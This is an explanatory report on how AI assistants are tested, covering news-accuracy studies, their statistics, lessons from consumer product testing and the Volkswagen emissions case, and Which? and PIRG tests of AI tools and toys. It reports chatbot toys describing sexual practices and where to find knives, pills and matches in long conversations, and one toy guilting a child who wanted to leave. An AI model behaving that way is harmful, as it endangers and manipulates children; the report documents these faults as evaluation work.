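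On accuracy alone, the four tests look much closer. The broadcasters found significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent of answers, NPR's chatbots had accuracy problems in about 25 per cent, and the figure was near 30 per cent for both the Stanford free answers and NewsBench. Some of this closeness is luck, because the testers used different thresholds for an error. In the broadcasters' data, 17 per cent of answers had a significant problem with general accuracy, leaving quotes aside, but 48 per cent had at least a minor one. Forum AI counted any verifiable factual error, so 48 per cent may be the fairer figure to compare with its result.

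### How one answer can pass and fail

A question in the Stanford test from 11 February 2026 asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 divided the number of licences in 2023, 357,053, by the province's population in 2019, 5,130,251, and gave the result as about 6.05 per 100 people, when it is actually 6.96. It then picked 6,240 licences per 100,000 people as the closest option to its own figure, and this happened to be correct. GPT-5 scored full marks, but a journalist marking the whole answer for accuracy would have found a wrong rate and mismatched years.

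Grok 4, by contrast, was unlucky with a question about the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*. The BBC had written "about six million". Grok found the figures for each season on Wikipedia, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose five million. The software marked this wrong because it differed from the BBC's article, though a journalist who checked the calculation might well have preferred Grok's answer.

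Results can also differ because tests treat missing sources differently. Gemini 3 Pro gave no source in about 15 per cent of its answers. This did not lower its Stanford scores, but each of those answers would have had a significant sourcing problem under the broadcasters' rules.

Even within NPR's test, how an answer is judged depends on the statistic. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI presented the false story as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, adding in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk. But its comparison of chatbots with search engines counted only answers that did not challenge the story at all, and Meta AI's late caveat was a challenge of sorts.

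### Product or API, and when

Suzgun and colleagues wanted to test the systems that the public uses, but they sent their questions by API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured the difference this can make by sending identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by API and through the ordinary chat page, within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher by API on average, and the ranking of the systems sometimes changed. Adding the publicly known parts of the chat products' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap.

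A gap of that size cannot explain why one test finds problems in 12 per cent of answers and another in 45 per cent, but it could easily reorder the top of the Stanford ranking, where 0.6 points separate first from second. The gap may also be different for news, because Wang and colleagues switched off web search where they could and told Gemini not to use it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, found that APIs and chat pages display different websites, so an API test is weak evidence about the links a user would see.

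The date of a test matters because developers change their products without notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that even a model with a fixed name is "a moving target". The news changes too. NewsGuard (2025) found in its own audits that chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in 2024 and 35 per cent a year later, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28 per cent in January 2026. NewsGuard draws its claims from current news, so the rate could change because of the chatbots or because of the claims. Reusing old questions would help to separate the two, but companies can change how their products respond to questions they know about. After NPR showed Microsoft the searches on which its AI summaries had failed, those searches stopped producing summaries.

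### How precise is 45 per cent?

If the broadcasters' 2,709 answers were independent of one another, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 2,709), or about 2 percentage points either way. But all the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, and if ChatGPT answers a question about tariffs badly in German, it may well do so in Dutch too. Another answer to the same question therefore adds less information than an answer to a new one.

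Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of answers to each question, about 90, and ρ measures how alike those answers are, with 0 meaning no more alike than answers to different questions. The broadcasters published no value for ρ. If it were 0.05, a modest assumption, the variance would be multiplied by about 5.5 and the margin of error by the square root of that, bringing it to about 4.4 points. The 2,709 answers would then give about as much precision as 500 independent ones.

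The true figure could then be anywhere from about 41 to 49 per cent, still far from 12 or 90. Anyone planning another round could shrink the margin to about 2.2 points by spreading the same number of answers over 300 questions instead of 30. NPR's test was much smaller, with 180 chatbot answers about 15 stories, and on the same assumption its figure of three-quarters has a margin of about 8 points.

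These margins account only for chance in which questions and answers were sampled. If a newsroom marks too harshly, marking more answers won't correct the error.

### Would another marker agree?

Measuring how often raters agree could show how much a test's results depend on who marks the answers. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement due to chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two journalists each find a significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, they would agree on about half the answers by chance. If they actually agreed on 75 per cent, kappa would be about 0.5, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

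The share of answers with significant accuracy problems ranged from 8 per cent at one broadcaster to 40 per cent at another. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, that range is too wide to be due to chance. Broadcasters that share a language, such as ARD, ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, which all tested in German, could swap answers to find out how much of the difference comes from stricter marking. If each of the 271 journalists had marked one answer from another newsroom, the study would have had 271 answers with two independent marks.

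Machine judges are easier to compare. The three language models that marked the Stanford free answers all agreed on 95 per cent of them, with a three-marker kappa of 0.915. They were consistent, but they could all make the same mistake, and all three would follow a faulty answer key. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, was also among the models under test. Suzgun and colleagues plan to check a sample against human marks.

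Forum AI compared its judges with people and reports 86 per cent agreement with its experts' consensus. This is the right comparison, but that level of agreement leaves a lot of room for error. If the figure applies to the accuracy marks and every disagreement ran in the same direction, the experts might have found factual errors in as few as 16 per cent of answers or as many as 44 per cent, rather than the 30 per cent the judges found.

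### What would the alternative have scored?

Of the four tests, only NPR's has a baseline that helps someone decide what to use to check a rumour. For that baseline, the reviewers looked at the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex. A search engine failed if the only relevant results repeated the false story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

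The rule is lenient towards search engines because one sound link is enough to pass, even though a user may click on a different one. It is also lenient towards chatbots because it ignores muddled answers. Studying what people believe after using each tool would be a better test, but slower and more expensive.

Suzgun and colleagues wanted a human baseline but could not arrange for people to answer the questions on the same day as the models. People might have done worse than the best models. One question was what time a town councillor in British Columbia learned that his wife had survived a school shooting, and many people would miss a detail like that even with a search engine.

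### What journalists and computer scientists each bring

Journalists are good at noticing errors that look like correct answers. In NewsBench, Claude credited two quotes to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had credited them to Adelita Grijalva. In the broadcasters' study, Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy is banned in Czechia, but Czech law neither bans nor permits it. A marker without local knowledge could easily have missed that error. Journalists can also judge whether an error would mislead anyone. An editor reading the Stanford questions would probably have questioned some of the answers in the key. The researchers found and corrected four faulty items.

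Computer scientists know how to find out why a system fails. The broadcasters could show that assistants gave old or wrong information, but not how often search was at fault. The Stanford team came much closer to an answer by switching search off, changing one detail at a time and putting every question to all the models at once. They also released their code and data, so others can repeat or challenge the marking.

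Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes one way to combine these skills. Experts try out draft criteria on real answers while staff watch for points where the experts disagree. The company then revises the criteria, and brings in AI judges only once the experts mark consistently. A broadcaster and a university could work in the same order and publish the agreement figures. Journalists would mark a few hundred answers twice before a language model marked the thousands that no newsroom has time to read.

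## How do consumer organisations test ordinary products?

Consumer organisations buy goods in shops, test them side by side and publish the results, so that people can compare rival products before buying one. The American organisation Consumer Reports began in 1936. In Britain, Which? has tested products for more than 60 years. In 1964 the German parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, which has since carried out about 6,800 tests. All three have faced problems that testers of AI assistants now face, such as how to combine several criteria into one verdict and how to respond when a company disputes it.

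### Choosing and buying

No organisation can test everything on sale. Which? covers almost 4,000 products and services a year and, according to its *How we test*, concentrates on top sellers and products with new features. Its analysts follow the market, and it asks its members what they want tested. *Why we test what we test* reports that Which? dropped wine coolers and smart plugs in 2025 and has recently started testing running shoes and toothpaste. Choosing by sales makes the results useful to the most buyers, though a small firm's excellent product may never be tested.

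The tester then buys the products anonymously, because a manufacturer that knew which washing machine was going to the laboratory could pick out a good one. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* describes how staff and "secret shoppers" pay the full retail price in the same places as other customers. The organisation accepts no free samples for its ratings. It buys paint and food in several parts of the country, because these can vary by climate or region. Stiftung Warentest also buys anonymously, and uses mystery shoppers to test services. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is to test it through an ordinary account on the public app.

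Which? makes an exception for products too new to have enough rivals for a comparison. An expert tries the product, which is often on loan from the manufacturer, and writes a "First Look" review. Which? puts a separate logo on these reviews so that readers can tell them from full lab tests.

### Testing to a fixed protocol

Consumer organisations put every product in a category through the same tests, which should resemble the way people use it. Which? rolls heavy barrels over each mattress 30,000 times to reproduce about ten years of tossing and turning. A robotic arm makes calls and takes pictures on smartphones, as a person would on a typical day, to measure how long the battery lasts. Stiftung Warentest hires independent laboratories and tells them exactly what to do, while Consumer Reports does most of its testing itself.

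A laboratory test lasting a few weeks cannot show whether a dishwasher will break down in its fourth year, so Consumer Reports also invites roughly 3 million members a year to answer surveys about products they own. It combines their answers on reliability and satisfaction with its lab results.

Stiftung Warentest consults manufacturers before it tests anything. For each comparative test, it convenes a panel of experts from industry, consumer groups and neutral bodies to discuss which products to include, which properties matter and how to measure them. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) publishes a handbook for the industry members, *Leitfaden für die Sachverständigen der Industrie bei der Stiftung Warentest* (2016). BDI also urges them to press for realistic criteria and sensible weights, and to suggest wording for the published results. The foundation makes the final decision, but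 if it goes against the panel's advice, it must record its reasons in writing.

### Turning measurements into a verdict

A product's overall score depends on how much weight the tester gives each measurement. Suppose washing machine A scores 90 for cleaning and 50 for energy use, while machine B scores 70 and 80. If cleaning makes up 70 per cent of the total, A wins by 78 to 73. If the two count equally, B wins by 75 to 70. A buyer who cares mostly about electricity bills needs to see the separate scores as well as the total.

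An average can also hide a dangerous fault. A pushchair that traps a child's fingers should not get a good overall score because it is easy to steer. Which? therefore gives its "Don't Buy" verdict to any product that fails its safety tests, however well it does on everything else. Stiftung Warentest can similarly lower a product's overall grade if its safety grade is bad.

The public broadcasters' study of AI assistants applied this kind of rule to all five criteria, including sourcing. A consumer organisation would more likely apply the rule only to serious factual errors and count sourcing as part of an overall score.

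A verdict also has to distinguish better products from worse ones. Stiftung Warentest awarded 1,583 quality grades in 2004, and only 97, about 6 per cent, were "mangelhaft" (unsatisfactory), the lowest grade. Forum AI's finding that 90 per cent of chatbot answers about elections failed may be a fair warning, but on its own it does little to help a reader choose a chatbot.

### Comment, publication and retesting

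Before publishing, Stiftung Warentest sends manufacturers the main findings about their own products, usually without the grades, so they can point out mistakes. Consumer Reports has resisted doing this. Jim Guest, its president in 2007, said that it could consult experts while designing a test without having to share its results ahead of time. Advance notice can help testers catch an error, such as testing the wrong model, but it also gives a company time to prepare a campaign or go to court.

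Manufacturers bring out new models, so consumer organisations have to keep their reviews current after publishing them. Which? adds tests of new products and removes reviews that are out of date.

### Sharing the cost of a test

Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing, rating and reviewing. Few national groups could afford anything like that, so many share tests through International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), a non-profit consortium founded in 1990 and owned by its members. ICRT has more than 30 member organisations, some with over five million subscribers and others with fewer than 10,000. It runs more than 60 large continuous joint tests a year, using about 50 independent laboratories.

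In a hypothetical case where 15 organisations equally share the €300,000 cost of a washing machine test, each pays €20,000 and can publish the results to its own readers. Small members also get access to technical knowledge that they could not afford to keep on staff. Members pay an annual fee that depends on which of three classes they belong to. ICRT's application form (2021) put the fee at €143,424 for the top class and €6,000 for the lowest, plus a one-off payment for shares.

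Sharing test results works well for washing machines because the same model cleans equally well in Lisbon and Copenhagen. The broadcasters also ran their study jointly, but an AI assistant that answers well in English may answer badly in Czech, and checking the Czech answer takes local knowledge. The broadcasters could therefore share the questions and marking rules, but each had to do its own marking.

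### Euro NCAP and its stars

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, gives new cars up to five stars for safety. European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies support it, but it does not belong to any government or to the car industry. Its members have included the British, German and French governments, the German motoring club ADAC, Consumers International and Thatcham Research, which works mainly for motor insurers. Cars can be sold without any stars, but the tests are generally stricter than the legal requirements.

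Euro NCAP published its first results in February 1997. The Rover 100, a popular small car in Britain, got one star, and four rivals got two, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. In the Rover's crash test, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the results put off so many buyers that the car soon went off sale. Manufacturers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 earned four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so, according to Euro NCAP (1997).

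Volvo must have designed the S40 well before the first results, so its success showed only that the other manufacturers were wrong about what was possible. The following years are better evidence that ratings changed design. The Renault Laguna earned five stars in 2001, a small car did so in 2004, and within a few years five stars were typical. Manufacturers that had attacked the programme began advertising their stars. The European Commission cites research from the 2000s that found cars with three or four stars about 30 per cent safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. It credits both legislation and Euro NCAP, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

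Pedestrians benefited much less at first. When the Commission wrote, only one car had earned four stars for protecting them, and fewer than 7 per cent had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only once a new law came into force. Pedestrian protection probably lagged because buyers will pay to protect themselves and their families but care less about strangers in the road. Ratings of AI products could have the same weakness when the products harm people other than the customer.

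If Euro NCAP had kept its tests the same, buyers would have learned little from its ratings once most cars had five stars. It keeps five stars as the maximum but, by its own account, makes the criteria stricter every three years and labels each rating with the year whose rules applied. A rating expires after six years, and newly built cars of that model become "unrated" unless Euro NCAP has reassessed them. Euro NCAP (2023) explains that, to set the thresholds for 2026 to 2028, a working group looked at the scores of recent cars and predicted how later ones would do.

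Euro NCAP's 2026 rules are the biggest revision since it introduced an overall rating in 2009. Euro NCAP (2025) divides the assessment into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash, with a minimum score for each. A car that protects its passengers very well still loses stars if it is bad at avoiding crashes. Drivers had complained about irritating warnings and systems that pull at the steering wheel, so testers now drive cars on ordinary roads as well as on the test track.

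A full Euro NCAP assessment usually needs at least six cars, four of which the testers destroy, and costs several hundred thousand euros. The programme has nevertheless become a favourite model for people who want public ratings of AI.

### The car-seat test that went wrong

On 4 January 2007, Consumer Reports published a test of 12 infant car seats and found only two worth buying. It said most of the others had "failed disastrously" in simulated side crashes. About a hundred frightened parents contacted NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that night. The agency bought 11 of the 12 seats and repeated the test as Consumer Reports had described it. NHTSA's head, Nicole Nason, said the results were very different (KPBS, 2007).

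Consumer Reports (2007) withdrew the article on 18 January, as soon as NHTSA's information raised doubts about the speed of the tests. The magazine had wanted to reproduce a side impact at 38 miles per hour, the speed at which NHTSA tests cars. Fitzgerald (2007), in *Consumer Reports vows to do better*, explains what happened instead. When one car hits another of the same weight from the side, the two share the momentum, and the car that was hit moves off at about half the speed:

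38 × m = v × 2m, so v = 19 miles per hour.

The laboratory moved the seats at 38 miles per hour, as if the struck car had taken on the full speed of the car that hit it, so the seats went through the equivalent of a crash at more than 70 miles per hour. Doubling the speed of a crash quadruples its energy.

Consumer Reports asked two outside experts, a former NHTSA research director and a former head of the insurers' crash-test institute, to find out why nobody had noticed the mistake. They blamed its decision to develop the test with little outside advice. The organisation had long limited its contact with government and industry to protect its independence, which had kept away the people most likely to spot the mistake. The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007) reprints the changes that followed. Consumer Reports promised to consult outside experts on major new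 tests, to disclose its use of outside laboratories, and to examine more closely any result that clashed with real-world data. Guest would personally approve any report that called a product "Not Acceptable".

The correction worked well. Uri Simonsohn, a researcher at the Wharton business school, studied 5,471 online auctions of six models of car seat. As Knowledge at Wharton reports, each place that a seat gained or lost in the faulty ranking had moved its price by about 3 per cent. After the retraction, prices almost immediately returned to their earlier levels. A quieter correction might not have worked as well. Consumer Reports apologised publicly and wrote to nearly six million subscribers, and newspapers ran more than twice as many stories about the retraction as about the original report.

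Consumer Reports continued to test car seats after the mistake. In 2010 the manufacturer Evenflo recalled more than 18,000 seats after a frontal crash test by Consumer Reports (2010) showed that the seats could crack. In 2014 Consumer Reports introduced a new crash test for infant seats that had taken two and a half years to develop, according to its *New test methodology for evaluating infant child car seats* (2014).

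### What the law asks of a tester

In May 1970, Consumer Reports wrote that instruments heard through a new Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the case lasted years. The trial judge found the sentence false because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. The engineer who had supervised the test said he had meant movement along the wall, but the judge found this "impossible to believe", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc. (1984)* recounts. According to Papers Past's *Libel decision affirms freedom of press*, the court awarded Bose $115,296.

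To win, Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. An appeal court decided that Bose had not proved this, and the United States Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). The majority held that a badly chosen phrase does not show that its author knew it was wrong, and that appeal judges must examine the evidence of malice for themselves.

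The decision gives American testers considerable protection for honest mistakes, but less than people sometimes suppose. *'Actual malice' and product disparagement* (Tannenbaum, 2003) points out that the Court never decided whether the malice rule applies to criticism of products, because Bose had not disputed on appeal that it does. Most lower courts had assumed the same. Consumer Reports also did not win until 14 years after it published the review.

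Under German law, more depends on how the tester worked. In 1969 Stiftung Warentest published a test of ski bindings, and a leading manufacturer sued, alleging that the methods were unscientific and the choice of products unrepresentative. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in December 1975. BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest* lists the court's conditions. A test must be neutral and expert, and the tester must make a genuine effort to get the facts right, though it need not always succeed. The methods and conclusions must also be defensible, even if other experts would have chosen differently. Deliberate distortion or a deliberately one-sided selection of products would break these rules.

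In 1987 the same court rejected a complaint from a garden shredder manufacturer whose product had received a bad overall grade because of its safety result. The court allowed Stiftung Warentest to set stricter requirements than Germany's official technical standards. BDI, which represents the manufacturers, told its members in 2011 that they had little chance of winning such cases.

BDI also thought that a false statement of fact would almost never be the problem, since courts treat test verdicts as opinions. Three years later, Stiftung Warentest lost to the chocolate maker Ritter Sport over such a statement. In late 2013 it had graded the company's whole-hazelnut chocolate "mangelhaft". The laboratory had found piperonal, a substance with a vanilla-like flavour, and Stiftung Warentest concluded that it was synthetic, so the label's claim of natural flavouring was misleading. Ritter Sport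 and its supplier insisted that the piperonal came from plants. Two Munich courts sided with the company in 2014 and barred Stiftung Warentest from repeating the claim. The appeal court objected that readers would think the laboratory had detected artificial production, when the testers had only inferred it.

An AI tester could easily make the same mistake. After measuring that a chatbot's answers favour one party, it may write that the developer trained the chatbot to do so, which the tester usually cannot measure.

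### How road tests caught Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. Regulators normally tested emissions in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The university's engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. They also drove one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back.

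The Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times, yet both Volkswagens passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The engineers reported the gap in 2014 without knowing its cause. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency pressed Volkswagen for more than a year, while the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. In September 2015, with the regulators refusing to approve its next diesel models, Volkswagen finally admitted to them that its software detected the official test. The software relied on signals such as the steering wheel's position, and turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

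The university needed only cars that anyone could drive, a modest budget and a test that Volkswagen had not planned for. Getting the explanation required regulators with power over sales. Any tester that always uses the same published protocol risks being misled in a similar way, because a company can make its product do well only on that protocol. For AI assistants, the equivalent of a road test is to ask new questions from ordinary accounts and compare the results with those of the standard test.

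### What does not carry over to AI

If a manufacturer objects to a result, a tester can retest a washing machine it has kept in storage. This may not be possible with an AI assistant, because the developer can change it from one week to the next and withdraw the old version, leaving the saved answers as the only evidence. The broadcasters' results were already out of date for this reason when they were published. A six-year rating like a car's would be meaningless for an AI assistant.

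An AI developer also keeps control of its product during the test. A washing machine manufacturer that sees findings before publication cannot change the machines already in people's kitchens. But when NPR showed Microsoft which Bing searches had produced bad AI summaries during its propaganda test, those searches stopped producing summaries. A tester could give a developer a fair hearing by showing it some of the failures and keeping other questions back for a second test.

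Repeated runs also matter more for AI assistants than for ordinary products. Two washing machines of the same model differ slightly, but an assistant can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong a minute later. If it gets a question right 80 per cent of the time, a tester who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of seeing an error, while one who asks five times has about a 67 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The result is an error rate, which is harder to put on a label than battery life in minutes.

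Nobody has agreed how many wrong answers make an AI assistant unfit for use. Consumer organisations have worked without official standards before, and some of Consumer Reports' methods later became part of industry standards. But without official standards, testers lose a useful check on their results. In 2007 the American government tested child seats only in frontal crashes, so Consumer Reports had no official side-impact results that might have shown that its own were wrong.

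## What have consumer groups found when testing AI products?

In September 2025 the British organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 common consumer questions and gave the best tool 71 out of 100. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI responded with statements. In November 2025 the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund reported that a talking teddy bear had discussed sex with its testers and told them where to look for knives. In response to the report, OpenAI cut off the bear maker's access to its models, and the maker stopped selling the bear.

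### How Which? tested AI advice

In *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, Which? reports testing ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews with questions about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. The researchers used a clean browser each time, on a simulated computer that they could reset between runs, so nothing stored on the computer after one question could affect the next answer. The test therefore also left out anything an assistant might remember about a regular user.

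Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the answers on accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility". The last covered warnings, such as advice to see a doctor before acting on a health answer. Which? then combined the marks into one score for each tool.

### What the assistants got wrong

Which? included a deliberate mistake in one question, which asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British account for tax-free saving or investing, and the allowance is only £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. The mistake resembled the false details in the Stanford news test, but Which? would have needed dozens of such questions to measure how often assistants miss these errors.

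Many of the other wrong answers gave a rule without its exceptions. Copilot said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, but only people who need a visa must have it, and UK residents don't need one. AI Overviews and Meta AI said that customers with slow broadband can leave any contract without a penalty, but only some providers have signed up to the voluntary code that allows this. Such answers sound right to most people, but helpline staff are well placed to catch them because they deal with the exceptions at work.

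Some of the marks depended on Which?'s own opinion. Gemini advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? advises against this because it can deadlock the dispute or put the customer in breach of contract, but another adviser might see the unpaid money as the customer's only leverage.

The sources were sometimes poor as well. AI Overviews relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread to say when to book flights. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed the government's free service for claiming tax refunds alongside companies that charge high fees to do it. Which? has found adverts for similar companies, selling US visa services, around ordinary search results. It did not test a search engine on the same 40 questions, so its results don't show whether the AI tools made people more likely to pay such a company.

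Which? also commissioned a survey of 4,189 adults that month. It found that 19 per cent always or often relied on AI for medical advice and 12 per cent for legal advice.

### Why 40 questions cannot separate 71 from 69

Another 40 questions of the same kind would have given each tool a somewhat different score. How different depends on how much a tool's marks vary between questions, which Which? left out of its press release. Suppose the marks have a standard deviation of 25 points, so that a tool averaging 70 often scores as low as 45 or as high as 95 on a single question. The margin of error is then

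1.96 × 25 ÷ √40 ≈ 7.7,

or about 8 points either way.

| Tool | Questions | Score | Likely range on this assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 40 | 71 | 63–79 |
| Google AI Overviews | 28 | 70 | 61–79 |
| Gemini | 40 | 69 | 61–77 |
| Copilot | 40 | 68 | 60–76 |
| ChatGPT | 40 | 64 | 56–72 |
| Meta AI | 40 | 55 | 47–63 |

Which? asked all the tools the same questions, which makes a comparison between two of them slightly more precise, because a hard question lowers both scores. If the marks of two tools have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 8 points, compared with 11 if the marks are unrelated. Perplexity's 2-point lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance, its 7-point lead over ChatGPT is borderline, and its 16-point lead over Meta AI is almost certainly not due to chance. On the same assumptions, Which? would need about 600 questions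 to establish a difference of 2 points.

Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? marked 228 answers instead of 240. Which? adjusted the AI Overviews score in proportion and considers it comparable with the others. The scores are comparable only if the 12 missing questions were about as hard as the rest. If Google tends to leave out overviews on difficult subjects, the 28 were easier. Comparing all six tools on those 28 questions would have avoided the problem.

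The AI scores also lack the safety rule that Which? applies to ordinary products, so an assistant could give dangerous medical advice once, do well on the other 39 questions and still come top. Separate scores for money, law, health and travel would help a reader with a tax question, but with roughly ten questions on each subject, the margins of error would be about twice as wide as for the overall score.

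### How the companies replied

None of the companies that replied disputed a particular mark. Google pointed to Gemini's reminders to double-check information and consult professionals on legal, medical or financial matters. Microsoft said Copilot gives linked citations, and encouraged people to verify its answers. Meta did not comment, and Perplexity did not respond.

OpenAI recommended using ChatGPT's search tool when researching consumer products, and called GPT-5, then its latest default model, its most accurate yet. The advice may be good, but Which? points out that search options are often switched off by default. A consumer test should measure the default. Testing ChatGPT with search on and off would show how much OpenAI's advice helps. Which? could also have named the model behind each tool, which would have made its result easier to interpret.

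### How PIRG tested AI toys

The US PIRG Education Fund has published 40 annual reports on dangerous toys, mostly about hazards such as lead paint, loose magnets and small parts. For the 2025 edition, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four toys that contain AI chatbots, for a total of $494:

- Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio for ages 3 to 12, which has no connection with xAI's model of the same name
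- Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, with no stated age range
- Miko 3, a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face, for ages 5 to 10
- Robot MINI, a plastic robot that could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test

The researchers set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3; Kumma had no age setting. They asked the toys where to find knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs, violence and religion. They began with short exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation continues, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025. The researchers also told each toy that they had to leave, and looked at privacy and parental controls.

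In short exchanges, all three toys mostly avoided adult subjects. Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects, although it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 said where to find plastic bags and matches. Kumma said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising the child to ask an adult.

In longer conversations, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researchers had not mentioned. One trigger word was an adult term that PIRG concedes a child is unlikely to use. But R.J. Cross, who worked on the tests, told the *New York Times* that very basic prompts were enough and that nobody had needed to hack the toy. Walker reports in *FoloToy AI toy bear 'Kumma' speaks of sex, knives and pills* that the bear recommended dating apps when testers asked where to find a match.

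Miko 3 usually retained nothing from one question to the next, so its conversations were unlikely to drift towards such subjects. This probably made the toy duller but safer. It did worse when the researchers tried to stop playing. When one asked how it would feel if they left, it answered, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When another said they wanted to play with friends, it started a nursery rhyme video. Testing only for forbidden words would have missed this behaviour.

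### What a few conversations can prove

Murray and colleagues describe their results for AI toys as a sample because the toys are as changeable as other chatbots. By contrast, the test for loose magnets in American safety rules uses a cylinder 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide, and whether an object fits inside does not change from one day to the next.

A sample of conversations may be enough to show that a toy is unsafe. A parent can decide against buying a bear without knowing whether it gives sexual advice in 2 or 20 per cent of long conversations. A good result is much weaker evidence that a toy is safe. If a toy gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of conversations, a tester has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one in 20 conversations, and would need about 300 to raise that to 95 per cent. PIRG found that Curio's rocket had fairly strong safeguards, but a *New York Times* reporter's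 friend had got another Curio toy, with more aggressive prompting, to say where to find bleach, knives, matches and guns.

PIRG published no failure rates. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that advises parents about media and technology, tested three AI toys and judged 27 per cent of their outputs unsuitable for children. A rate like this depends heavily on the questions asked, so it does not mean that a child would get an unsuitable answer more than a quarter of the time. It would be useful for comparing toys if testers asked every toy the same questions.

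### What happened to the bear

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then paused sales of all its products for a safety audit.

FoloToy soon began selling its toys again after what it called a full week of review and testing, according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. Harding (2025) reports in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that PIRG retested Kumma in December and found that it no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light matches.

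FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* presents the pause as voluntary and quotes PIRG's remark that the bear was "better behaved" as outside validation. The bear did improve, but the reported results cover faults that PIRG had already made public. A toymaker can block a few notorious words without making its toy safer on other subjects, and testers would have to ask questions the toymaker has not seen to find this out.

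### How much power did the test have?

FoloToy's bear depended on a model owned by OpenAI, which could withdraw it without a court order, a recall or proof that a child had been harmed. OpenAI also had a reputation to protect, since it had recently announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. Washing machine manufacturers rarely have a supplier that can disable their machines during a test. PIRG's toy tests led to a suspension in a day, while the Volkswagen emissions case took regulators more than a year after the road tests.

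But OpenAI's decision affected only one toymaker and one supplier, and Kumma let customers choose between models. It had the sexual conversations while running OpenAI's GPT-4o, but gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from the French company Mistral. Cutting off OpenAI's models would not have stopped those instructions. FoloToy says its toys do not rely on a single model supplier by default.

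After sales resumed, it was unclear which model the bear used. FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to a news agency report carried by LexisNexis. Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options in the bear's web portal and concluded that OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy appeared to be over. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been making a false claim or using another account. PIRG could hear the bear's answers but had no way to check where they came from.

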